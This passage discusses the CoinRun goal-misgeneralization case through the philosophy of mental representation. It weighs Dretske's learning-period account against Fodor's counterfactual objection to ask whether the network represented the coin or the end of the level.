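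The network mistook the end of the level for the coin only if one of its internal states represented the coin, and philosophers disagree about what makes a state represent something. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a learning period fixes what a state represents. While a child learns to recognize robins, a teacher corrects the child until a certain state occurs only when a robin is present. From then on the state means "robin", and if a finch sets it off, the child has made an error. In CoinRun, however, the learning period doesn't determine whether the network's state represented the coin or the end of the level, because the state occurred when the network was near both.

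Jerry Fodor objected to Dretske's proposal in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). He argued that learning has no principled end point, and that we must also consider what would have happened during the learning period. If a finch had appeared then, it would have set off the same state. The state was therefore linked to robins or finches all along, and the child's later response to a finch is not an error. By the same argument, the CoinRun network would have run past a displaced coin on the last day of training too, so it never represented the coin. A defender of Dretske could answer that displaced coins during training would have led to corrections, but those corrections would have produced a different network, so they don't show what this one represents.
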